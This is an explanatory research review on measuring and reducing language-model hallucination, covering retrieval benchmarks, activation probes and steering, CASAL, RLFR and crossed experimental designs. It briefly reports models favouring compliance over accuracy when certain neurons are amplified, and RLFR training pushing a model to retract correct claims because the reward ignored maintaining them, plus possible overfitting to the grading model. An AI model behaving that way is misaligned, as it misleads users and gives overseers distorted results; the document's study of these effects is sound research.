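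They also suggest that finding documents is only part of the difficulty. One of the questions asks whether a witness may testify that a man accused of assault had said, the night before, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. To answer, a model has to identify the applicable rule of evidence and correctly describe what a court decided. Even if a search engine finds the case, the model can still overstate the holding. Neither study compared the same model using a legal database and using the open web, so the advantage of the legal database remains unmeasured.

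### Tasks, document collections and readers

Retrieval helps most reliably when a question has a short answer given explicitly on an accessible page. Fan and colleagues quote SimpleQA accuracies of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with web search. OpenAI tested the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini without search, and it got 22% right, but part of that gap comes from differences between the models. Because some SimpleQA questions are flawed, GPT-5 Thinking with search has little room left to improve on the benchmark.

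Search has much less room to help on topics that the model already knows well. Fan and colleagues report that the GPT-5 family has a hallucination rate of about 1% without browsing on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects, so search can lower the rate by at most about one percentage point. A developer who tested a search tool only on LongFact would think it nearly useless, whereas results from SimpleQA alone would lead them to expect far too much from it in legal work.

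Between these extremes, the gain depends on what the document collection covers. HalluHard's research and medical questions are a favourable case because Fan and colleagues wrote them from papers and guidelines that were already available online. A company's questions about its own contracts or machines may not be covered by the documents being searched.

HalluHard did not give several models the same documents, so it cannot show how far the gain depends on the model reading them. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes CiteVQA, a benchmark that comes closer. Researchers at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging about 41 pages. A model scores only if its answer is right and it points to the exact paragraph, table or figure that contains the evidence.

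Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, scoring 76 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone but only 59 when the citation also had to be right. The strongest open model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, scored 22.5, and most of the smaller open models scored below 10. Models from the Gemini 3 series found the correct page more than 87% of the time, compared with just under 58% for the Qwen model. The share of the evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found fell from about 69% to 55% when the answer required several documents.

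An answer can be correct even when its pointer is wrong. GPT-5.4 may have read the right passage but marked the wrong place, or it may have answered from memory. These scores therefore overstate how often weaker reader models get the facts wrong, although in law or medicine an answer that can't be traced to its source may be of little use even if it is correct.

Even when only the answer is scored, accuracy depends on the model that reads the retrieved pages. Lin and colleagues gave two Llama models the relevant Wikipedia pages for the same SimpleQA questions, and the larger one, which had also been through post-training, scored about 25 points higher. Both models already had the relevant pages, so the gap did not come from search or selection.

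Google's FACTS benchmark tests models from memory and with live web search, but the two tests use separate sets of questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure what search adds. Hacks/Hackers reports in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* that the benchmark runs its searches through Brave, which should remove some of the differences between the developers' own search tools. Hacks/Hackers also points out that a Google model leads the benchmark.

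## Evidence from inside the model

All the tests so far measure only a model's answers. With an open model, researchers can also examine the activations that lead to an answer. Trained abstention relies on some internal signal of what the model doesn't know. If the base model already has that signal, post-training may only need to connect it to the words "I don't know". If post-training creates the signal, that signal may work only for the kinds of question used in training.

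### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. To train a probe, researchers collect examples labelled true or false, run each through the model and record one layer's list, often the one for the last token. They then fit a simple classifier, typically logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the example is false.

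The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false example as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Steering changes these numbers instead of reading them. Subtracting the average activations for true examples from the average for false ones gives a direction, d. While the model generates its answer, a program adds a multiple of d to the activations h at a chosen layer:

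h_new = h + α × d

The later layers then use the altered numbers, which can change the next token. The size of α sets how far the numbers move, and its sign sets whether they move towards the false examples or away from them. At α = 0, the model behaves as before.

### Before and after post-training

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained separate probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and on the version Meta tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the AUROC of the best single-layer probe on TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues.

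| Test set | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.939 | 0.953 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | 0.963 | 0.970 |
| FaithDial | 0.951 | 0.953 |
| Mean | 0.951 | 0.959 |

Detection is only very slightly better in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, though Lee and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens the signal. Text length alone scored at most 0.610, so it doesn't fully explain the probes' results.

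However, the researchers supplied the true and false texts, and a probe that spots a false statement in supplied text may not detect that the model is about to invent one. Lee and colleagues tested this on an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, using 817 examples based on answers the model had generated. The direction that separated supplied true and false texts scored 0.477 on these answers, no better than chance. The table therefore shows that a base model represents a difference between true and false text, but not that it represents which facts it doesn't know.

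*H-Neurons* provides better evidence because it uses the models' own answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six instruction-tuned models each TriviaQA question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong, and measured how much each neuron (a single unit in the network) contributed while the model wrote the answer. They fitted a probe to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that set most neurons' weights to zero. The remaining neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, were enough to predict wrong answers well above chance.

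They next applied each probe, without refitting it, to the corresponding base model. The probes still beat chance for all six models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the biomedical set BioASQ. Post-training had also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of the average neuron. A single probe that works on both versions is stronger evidence of a shared signal than two separately trained probes would be, but it doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

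*Do I Know This Entity?* comes closer to showing this. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into a few active features from a much larger set. These autoencoders were trained only on Google's base Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

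One feature was active on names such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another on made-up names such as Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine". Both did so across all four kinds of entity.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model with these features. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously refused to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

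The added vector was about twice as large as the activations, so these results show what the direction can do rather than how much it matters in normal use. In a second test, which is more informative about normal use, Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that the chat model could no longer write to the unknown-entity direction, and it refused far less often. The chat model therefore seems to rely on a signal that the base model already had, and post-training seems to have connected that signal to refusal. Gao and colleagues also cite circuit-tracing case studies in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that link hallucinations to particular activations.

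This could explain why trained abstention often carries over to new topics, as it did with KARL. But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it, so a known-entity feature could also lead it to guess. That may be why the models Fan and colleagues tested hallucinated more about obscure real things than about invented ones, though nobody has checked whether the feature is active on their questions.

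### Signals that are readable but hard to use

A probe can succeed by reading information that has little influence on the answer. In a small test, Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B at one layer on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where its accuracy was about 33%. Steering along the difference between averages changed accuracy by 5.8 points from one end of their range of α to the other, and the results at both extremes fell outside those for ten random directions. When they steered along the weights of the full probe, accuracy stayed between 32.5% and 33.0%, even though the full probe was a much better detector on this model and dataset, with an AUROC of 0.943 against 0.815.

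This result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because it comes from one model and one dataset, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction's sign. The main text defines the direction as pointing towards false text, but the appendix treats adding it as a move away from false text.

Intervening on the hallucination-associated neurons has also given mixed results. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. They interpret this as a general tendency to favour compliance over accuracy. None of these tests measures false answers to ordinary factual questions, and Gao and colleagues concede that suppressing the neurons alone doesn't control hallucination well enough.

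Two later experiments tested factual answers directly. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) switched such neurons off in three models. The hallucination rate changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) did the same in Gemma 3 4B, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall may have been unrelated to hallucination. The researchers also graded refusals as wrong, so more refusals would have looked like lower accuracy.

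These interventions may do so little because the neurons are redundant. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues identified in Gemma across three datasets, 19 were closely correlated in activity with neurons the probe had not selected. A probe designed to use few neurons selects one from such a group more or less arbitrarily, and switching that one off may leave the others carrying the same information.

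### Probes on new topics

The same two experiments gave conflicting results on how well probes transfer. Vaddi and Vaddi trained probes in six fields on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the field used for training and 0.563 in the others. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it mostly ranked right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different fields.

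But the tests differed in task as well as field. The six tests included answering trivia questions, labelling the sentiment of financial phrases and finding vulnerable code, and a wrong sentiment label is hardly a hallucination in the usual sense. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in each direction. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both require structured reasoning, but both tests are also multiple choice, which may be the simpler explanation.

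Cavus and colleagues varied the task less, using three sets of open questions. The table shows how well probes on Gemma 3 4B transferred between these sets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, so guessing scores 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.811 | 71% |
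| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 0.868 | 78% |
| TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 0.721 | 65% |
| BioASQ | BioASQ | 0.969 | 91% |
| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 0.626 | 50% |
| BioASQ | Natural Questions | 0.646 | 50% |
| Natural Questions | BioASQ | 0.809 | 54% |

The trivia probe worked well on biomedical questions. The biomedical probe did best on its own subject but transferred worst, so choosing a probe by its score on the training topic would have been a mistake. The probe in the last row ranked biomedical answers fairly well but classified them little better than chance, presumably because the threshold it had learned was wrong for the new questions. Resetting the threshold would take labelled biomedical answers.

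More labels don't necessarily restore full performance. Lee and colleagues used 500 labelled examples to adapt probes on Mistral-7B to a new dataset, and the average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset. The directions separating true from false text were similar in two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different categories, but nearly perpendicular between datasets. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different internal patterns. If so, a probe would have more trouble with a new kind of error than with a new subject.

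### Training the effect of steering into the weights

Steering normally has to run every time the model answers. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed CASAL, a method that trains its effect into the model:

1. They ask the model each question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right, and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. They drop the rest.
2. They average the activations for each group at one layer, at the last token of the question. The difference gives two opposite steering vectors. Adding the appropriate vector to a question's activations gives a target.
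3. They train part of that layer to bring its activations close to the targets, then put it back into the model.

The training compares activations rather than answers, so it needs no examples of how to say "I don't know". Yang and colleagues report that CASAL cut hallucinations by about 30–40% on several sets of short questions. They measure hallucination as the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer. With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods that used 12,800. The table shows the results for questions the model already knew.

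| Known questions | Refused, before | Refused, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 18.2% | 19.9% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| TriviaQA | 7.9% | 7.3% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| EntityQA | 8.9% | 6.8% | 88.6% | 89.9% |

Yang and colleagues claim that CASAL doesn't harm performance on known questions. This fits the results on two of the three datasets, but accuracy on PopQA fell by 6 points. The PopQA refusal rate and accuracy add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the questions the model answered. If so, wrong answers rose from about 7% to 12% of the known PopQA questions, an increase that wouldn't show up in a count of hallucinations on unknown questions alone.

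CASAL and an established run-time steering method had similar hallucination rates on unknown questions. An operator can therefore get much the same reduction from scaffolding or from post-training, so we can't tell how far a method's benefit will generalise just from knowing which of the two it uses.

A fixed steering vector pushes every question the same way, including questions the model could answer. CASAL instead pushes known and unknown questions apart, so the trained layer has to distinguish them itself. Yang and colleagues report that its abstention extends to unknown questions from outside the training distribution. The probe results suggest that whether it extends to a new field will depend on how well the model's signal separates known from unknown questions there.

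### Different kinds of hallucination

The clearest test of whether an internal intervention also affects other kinds of error comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied five models that sometimes report objects that are not in the picture. This resembles a source error, except that the source is an image instead of a document.

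To find the parts of the network responsible for hallucination, the researchers added noise to the model's representation of the image until its answers were no better than chance. They then restored one component at a time and measured how far the model moved back towards the correct answer. Some components had more effect when the model had originally answered correctly, and others when it had hallucinated. The researchers reduced the output of the second group, typically to a quarter or a half of normal.

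On held-out questions about whether an object was present, suppressing the selected components cut hallucinations by 40–76%, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Suppressing random components instead tended to increase hallucinations slightly. The smallest reduction was in LLaVA, where the rate fell from 5% to 3%, or at most eight fewer errors on 400 questions.

Liu and colleagues then applied the same settings to AMBER, a benchmark that covers three kinds of hallucination.

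| Questions about | Models that clearly improved | Reduction in those models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | 4 of 5 | 10–42% |
| Relations between objects | 3 of 5 | 36–47% |
| Attributes of an object | 2 of 5 | 17–23% |

The gain was smaller on the new benchmark, even for the kind of question used to find the components. It extended to questions about relations in most models, but to questions about attributes in only two. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors about objects and relations come from associations between things that usually appear together, whereas errors about attributes may come from failing to extract visual detail precisely. If so, suppressing a bad guess would help with object and relation errors but could not supply the detail missing in attribute errors.

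The broad layout of the components was similar in all five models, but their exact positions differed. The positions in two sizes of InternVL3 were no more alike than those in models from different families. To use this intervention on another model, a developer would have to find the components again.

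## How to test which change produced an improvement

Developers often change a model and the system around it at the same time, then publish a single figure for the improvement. That figure doesn't show how much each change contributed, and the benefit of one change may depend on whether the other is present.

### Crossing the model with the scaffolding

The simplest crossed design runs an old and a new model on the same questions, each with and without scaffolding. This gives four error rates:

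| | No scaffolding | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | E₀₀ | E₀₁ |
| New model | E₁₀ | E₁₁ |

The new model's effect on its own is E₀₀ − E₁₀, and the scaffolding's effect on its own is E₀₀ − E₀₁. The total improvement is E₀₀ − E₁₁. The interaction is the part of the total that the two separate effects don't account for:

interaction = (E₀₀ − E₁₁) − (E₀₀ − E₁₀) − (E₀₀ − E₀₁) = E₁₀ + E₀₁ − E₀₀ − E₁₁

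The two effects add up if the interaction is zero and overlap if it is negative. The same arithmetic works for any two changes, such as the instruction and the gate that Hintsanen tested on GPT-4o. On the 50 handwritten items, the instruction alone lowered the hallucination rate by 30 points and the gate alone by 12. Together they also lowered it by 30, so the interaction was −12 and adding the gate to the instruction gave no further reduction. A positive interaction means that each change makes the other more useful, as with the models pre-trained to use an external store, which lost their advantage on short questions when the store was off.

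### RLFR as a worked example

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, describe a system that changes both the weights and the scaffolding, and they publish enough figures to fill in all four cells. They built it at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and call it RLFR, for reinforcement learning from feature rewards. They tested it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model that had already been through post-training. RLFR uses four probes, which the researchers trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search:

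1. As the model writes a long answer, one probe marks out each checkable claim and another estimates how likely it is to be false.
2. If the estimate reaches 0.7, the system asks the model to maintain, correct or retract the claim.
3. During training, the other two probes score the model's corrections and retractions, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely.
4. In use, the system inserts the correction or retraction into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

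The third step changes the model's weights, and the other steps change only the scaffolding around it. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, for example, the model described a raid on a logging operation, then added that no such raid had happened and that the government had seized company records.

The trained model and the scaffolding together reduced hallucinations by 58% on prompts that the researchers had kept out of training. The researchers divide this reduction into three parts. The trained model made fewer false claims even without the scaffolding, which accounts for 10 points. Placing corrections in the text accounts for another 35, because the model made fewer new errors in the text that followed. The remaining 13 came from the errors that the corrections and retractions resolved, minus any they introduced.

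This split credits the training only with the improvement it produces alone and attributes the rest to the scaffolding. The paper's detailed results also include the original model with the scaffolding, so the calculation can instead start with the scaffolding's effect alone. The table shows unresolved false claims per answer, calculated with the paper's formula and averaged over three random seeds, with the reduction from the starting point in brackets.

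| | No scaffolding | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | 12.0 (31.3%) |
| Trained model | 15.8 (10.0%) | 7.6 (56.6%) |

The combined reduction here is 56.6% rather than 58% because both results with inserted corrections use one attempt at each correction. The 58% figure comes from sampling 32 attempts and keeping the best, which the researchers did not do for the original model with inserted corrections. The other sampling settings were the same (temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64, which leave the output fairly random). Comparing 32 attempts from the trained model with one from the original would count the benefit of extra sampling as a benefit of training.

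Training therefore adds 10 points if it is applied first and about 25 if it is applied second, while scaffolding adds 31 points if applied first and about 47 if applied second. The interaction between them is about 15 points, which is more than training adds alone.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, produces a single split by averaging each change's gain over the possible orders. It gives about 18 points to training and 39 to the scaffolding. This split is fair in that neither share depends on which change comes first, but it doesn't predict what any operator would gain. An operator who already runs the monitoring system would gain 25 points by adopting the trained model, while one who adopted only the trained model would gain 10. Publishing all four cells is more useful than publishing any single split.

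Together, the two changes left 43% of the original errors. If each had independently removed a fixed proportion of whatever errors remained, they would have left 62% (0.90 × 0.687), so the interaction isn't just a result of subtracting percentages.

This is probably because much of what the model learned is useful only when it is prompted to correct itself. With the scaffolding on, the original model fixed or retracted 21% of the false claims that the probes caught, while the trained model fixed or retracted 56%. These corrections account for about 6 of the 15 points of the interaction. The other 9 came from the text written after the corrections, where new errors fell more for the trained model than for the original.

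A second training method shows that testing the weights alone can be misleading. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model directly on their correction and retraction data. Without the scaffolding, this model hallucinated very slightly more than the original, so a laboratory that tested only the weights would have abandoned the method. With the scaffolding, it achieved a 39.4% reduction, 8 points better than the original model with the same scaffolding. The researchers ran this test with only one seed, so the 8 points are uncertain.

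The 58% figure also needs care because it counts a retracted claim as resolved, even though the false statement remains in the answer, followed by a retraction. Training also made the model too ready to abandon correct claims. The probes wrongly flagged about one correct claim per answer. The original model stood by 29–44% of these, but the trained model changed or withdrew almost all of them. The reward encouraged this because it gave nothing for maintaining a claim. In about 3% of answers, the model went badly wrong. For example, it withdrew its whole account of the Silverthorne case, said it had never heard of the case, and then alternated between discussing it and retracting what it had written.

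Most of the reduction did not come from writing less. The trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer without the scaffolding, the same as the original model, and about 59 with it. Even if all four missing claims would have been false, they would explain less than half of the fall from 17.5 to 7.6 false claims per answer.

### One post-training recipe on several base models

RLFR starts from a model that is already an assistant, so its four cells don't measure the effect of pre-training. Researchers can isolate that effect by applying one post-training recipe to several base models and comparing the resulting assistants. They can isolate the effect of post-training by applying several recipes to one base model.

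*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), a recent experiment on fact-checking bias, comes close to doing both. It tested whether models judged the same claim false more often when the person posting it had a lower-status job, such as line cook instead of accountant. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 70B share a base model but had different post-training. OLMo-2 32B, also from the Allen Institute, has a different base model but shares post-training data with Tülu 3. The table shows how much post-training increased the bias, converted to approximate percentage points.

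| | Meta's recipe | Tülu 3 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| OLMo-2 32B base | No such model | +0.9 |

The bias appeared with the Tülu 3 recipe on both base models and did not appear with Meta's recipe on the one base model available. AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that the bias comes from the recipe. The argument has a small gap, because nobody knows whether Meta's recipe would have produced the bias on OLMo-2.

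In the same models, the direction of the shift in political bias followed the base model instead. Post-training made both Llama-based models more suspicious of posts labelled Republican than of posts labelled Democrat, and shifted OLMo-2 the other way. The effects were small and came from a secondary analysis of 552 claims, but they are a good reason not to assume that one stage of training causes all of a model's errors. Comparisons of released models suggest that the same test on hallucination might show that accuracy follows the base model and abstention follows the recipe. A laboratory would have to measure the two separately, for instance by asking each question once with abstention allowed and once with an instruction to guess.

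Abstention training is harder to apply consistently to two base models than most other kinds of training, because the examples depend on which questions a model can already answer. Both models should go through the same procedure for creating examples, which will produce different examples for each. A learning rate or other training setting chosen for one model may also suit another badly. Tuning each model separately, with the same budget for trying settings, is fairer than using identical settings for both.

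The term "base model" can also be misleading, because it sometimes refers to a model that has already been post-trained. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) applies one training method to seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Its "base models" are instruction-tuned versions, which their developers had already post-trained in different ways. Before the new training, they hallucinated in 7% to 43% of responses, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The experiment can show whether the method works on many starting models, but it can't show whether pre-training caused the differences between them.

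### Testing every stage of an open model

When a developer releases the weights from each stage of training, researchers can test each stage to see where an error rate changes. They can do this with OLMo-2 and Tülu 3. Kirichenko and colleagues used the Tülu 3 stages to show that the final stage of reinforcement learning made abstention worse.

AlDahoul and Zaki measured bias based on job status at four stages of OLMo-2: the base model, fine-tuning on example answers, preference training and the final model. The base model slightly favoured people with lower-status jobs. After fine-tuning, the model slightly disfavoured them, and later stages changed its answers little. In Tülu 3 70B, the bias grew at each of the three post-training stages, reaching a little over half its final size after the first. So even when two models share training data, finding the stage responsible for a bias in one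 doesn't show which stage was responsible in the other.

Knowing which training stage produced a change doesn't identify what in that stage caused it. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo-2 and found no single source that linked lower-status jobs with doubt. Repeating the fine-tuning with and without the suspected data would be the decisive test, but they leave that to future work.

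A base model is hard to compare with an assistant because it continues text instead of following instructions. Given only a question, it may write another question, which a grader would mark wrong even if the model had stored the answer. Researchers therefore put worked examples in the prompt. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) uses three examples for base models and puts the same three in the user's message for assistants. AlDahoul and Zaki used four examples at every stage, two true claims and two false ones.

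Identical examples make the stages comparable, but they can also change how an assistant behaves. If every example ends in a confident answer, the assistant may abstain less than it does for ordinary users, and the test will miss part of the improvement from post-training. A safer design includes an example that ends in "I don't know" and a second test of the finished assistant without examples.

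Even with examples, a model can fail a test in ways that could be mistaken for a finding. AlDahoul and Zaki would interpret a model's results only if it put at least half of its probability on the words "true" and "false", separated true claims from false ones reasonably well, and was more suspicious of someone with a record of false posts. Five of the 11 models they tested failed at least one of these conditions. After post-training, Olmo-3.1 32B put at most 3% of its probability on the two answer words, so any difference between its scores would have been close to meaningless. A hallucination test needs similar checks, such as a few easy questions that every stage should get right and some invented names that the assistant should decline to discuss.

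Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the question under study. In the same project, training changed the models' reactions to an emoji showing the poster's favourite colour as much as it changed their reactions to the job. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore counted a job effect only if it exceeded the typical change for irrelevant details. For hallucination, researchers could reword the prompt without changing its meaning and measure how much the error rate varies at each stage. A difference between stages no larger than this variation is weak evidence of improvement.

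An improvement that follows a change may have another cause. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tracks models on false statements they produced during training, and notes that scores on these statements generally rise afterwards. In one table, the score for the first group of questions rises from 66.3 at the start of training to 77.0 at the sixth checkpoint. Over the same period, the score for the last group rises from 65.4 to 78.4, even though the model had not yet produced that group's false statements. Some of the increase must therefore come from a general effect of training, which a comparison without the last group would have missed.

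### Emulating a combination that nobody has trained

Full base-model swaps are expensive because each new combination needs its own training run. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, found a way to approximate some combinations without any training. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, treats post-training as a set of adjustments to the base model's probabilities. It measures these adjustments in a small model and applies them to a large one:

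P(next token) ∝ P_large base × (P_small assistant / P_small base)

The program calculates this for every possible next token and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The right answer is Paris. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities for three possible replies.

| Reply | Small base | Small assistant | Ratio | Large base | Emulated large assistant |
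|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 30% | 48% | 1.6 | 50% | 86% |
| New York | 30% | 48% | 1.6 | 5% | 9% |
| 1955 | 40% | 4% | 0.1 | 45% | 5% |

The small assistant has learned to answer the question with a place but can't name the right one. The large base model can name the right place but might give the year instead. The ratio transfers only what the small assistant learned about the kind of answer to give, and the large model supplies the fact.

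With this method, Mitchell and colleagues could compare all four combinations of small or large pre-training with small or large post-training. Two were real assistants and two were emulations. They tested Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Combining a large base model with small-scale post-training produced nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between the small assistant and the large one. Combining a small base model with large-scale post-training mainly made the answers more helpful.

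This is some of the most direct evidence that factual accuracy depends more on pre-training than on post-training. However, the 70% is the gain from enlarging the base model first, so it depends on the order of the changes, as the RLFR split does. Errors in the emulation also affect it, so it isn't a pure measure of pre-training's share. The experiment varied model size, so it doesn't show how much a model of the same size would gain from better training text.

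The grading adds further doubt. GPT-4 counted the factual errors, and on a sample of 100 answers it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any error. The researchers had chosen a model that made errors in about half of its answers, so guessing would have matched the annotators about half the time. When the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements closely, they judged GPT-4 to be right in 77% of them, which suggests that hurried human checkers made more of the mistakes than GPT-4 did.

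Emulation may work less well for newer assistants that abstain. If a small assistant has learned to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer, the ratio will make the large model more likely to abstain on those questions too, even when it could answer them correctly. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured factual errors and helpfulness but not abstention.

### What to hold constant

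Researchers have to keep the rest of the test the same, whichever combinations they compare. Prompts are the hardest part to control, because a prompt developed on the old model may not suit the new one. Running the same prompt on both models shows what happens if an operator upgrades and changes nothing else. Choosing the best prompt for each model, using questions that aren't in the final test, shows how well each can perform with a prompt that suits it. If the new model is better only in the second comparison, the operator should expect to rewrite the prompt when upgrading.

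Both models should also have the same tools, document collections and number of attempts, as the comparison of one attempt with 32 shows. If the tools are part of the comparison, each model should be tested with and without them.

The same grader should score all the answers, without being told which system wrote them. Ideally it should differ from the one used in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for RLFR's probes and then graded the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini scores well. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand across both stages, which guards against gross mistakes. Regrading a sample with a different model would show whether the gain depends on the grader.

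Researchers should also compare the systems at the same answer rate, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. With four combinations, they can find the one that answers the fewest questions and withhold the least confident answers from the other three until all four answer the same number. For long answers, they can report the number of supported claims alongside the error rate.

To find out whether a gain generalises, researchers need to leave whole types of task out of training, not just individual questions. The RLFR test covered biographies, medicine, citations and law. All four also appeared in the training prompts, and every prompt asked for a long factual answer. The 58% result is therefore evidence about new questions of the same kind as those in training. A harder test would leave law and citations out of training and add short questions and summaries of supplied documents to the evaluation.

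Leaked test questions can distort a comparison even when both models are given the same test. If the questions were in the newer model's pre-training data but not the older one's, the leak will look like better knowledge. One check is to write new questions of the same type and difficulty after both models' training cutoffs, about facts that were public before the earlier cutoff. With more recent facts, the test would measure only how recent each model's data are. If the newer model leads by 10 points on the old questions and by 2 on the new ones, most of its lead probably comes from the leak.

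Choosing the main measure before seeing any results also helps. An early analysis by AlDahoul and Zaki adjusted for the model's general improvement and seemed to show a job bias in a 7-billion-parameter model, but the unadjusted change was close to zero, and on new claims it was slightly negative. A similar risk arises with hallucination, because researchers can choose between the wrong-answer share, the conditional rate and a relative reduction after seeing which looks best.

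### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a change lowers the wrong-answer share from 30% to 25%. If researchers ask each system a different random set of questions, the number needed per system is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good systems would wrongly appear different in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. Filling in the numbers gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 questions for each system. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many questions.

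Asking both systems the same questions is usually more efficient, because only the questions on which they differ provide evidence. Let b be the share of questions that only the old system gets wrong and c the share that only the new one gets wrong:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If the new system fixes 10% of the questions and breaks 5%, the net fall is still 5 points, but about 460 questions are enough. The reduction in sample size depends on how much the two systems' errors overlap. If their errors were unrelated, the new system would fix 22.5% of the questions and break 17.5%, and the formula would again give about 1,250. SimpleQA Verified, with 1,000 questions, would be slightly too small to detect this fall with separate sets, but more than large enough in the paired example.

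Interactions need larger tests because they combine four uncertain error rates instead of two. Detecting a 5-point interaction with separate question sets takes about 2,500 questions for each of the four combinations. Running all four on the same questions should reduce this number, again by an amount that depends on the overlap. A small test can therefore show that a combined system is better without showing whether its parts help each other.

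These calculations treat every question as independent, but the claims in a long answer are not, because one misunderstanding can produce several false statements. Although RLFR's 999 test prompts yielded more than 60,000 claims, the uncertainty is closer to that of 999 observations. Researchers should therefore calculate this uncertainty by resampling whole answers rather than individual claims.

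A claim about a recipe needs several runs, because chance during training can make two runs of the same recipe produce different models. Testing one model with 10,000 questions measures that model very precisely but doesn't show how different the next run's model would be.

### What outsiders can test on closed models

Someone who can only send requests to a closed model can still use the first crossed design in this section. They can test an old and a new version, each with search on and off or with and without a checking step, and calculate the interaction. Repeating the questions with an instruction to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did, also shows whether the newer model knows more or abstains more.

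Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the two versions came from pre-training and how much from post-training, because they have no access to the stages in between. AlDahoul and Zaki sent 36,000 requests to each of seven commercial models in October 2026. None of the models was more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs, but without the base models, the researchers could not tell whether post-training had removed such a bias or it had never been there.

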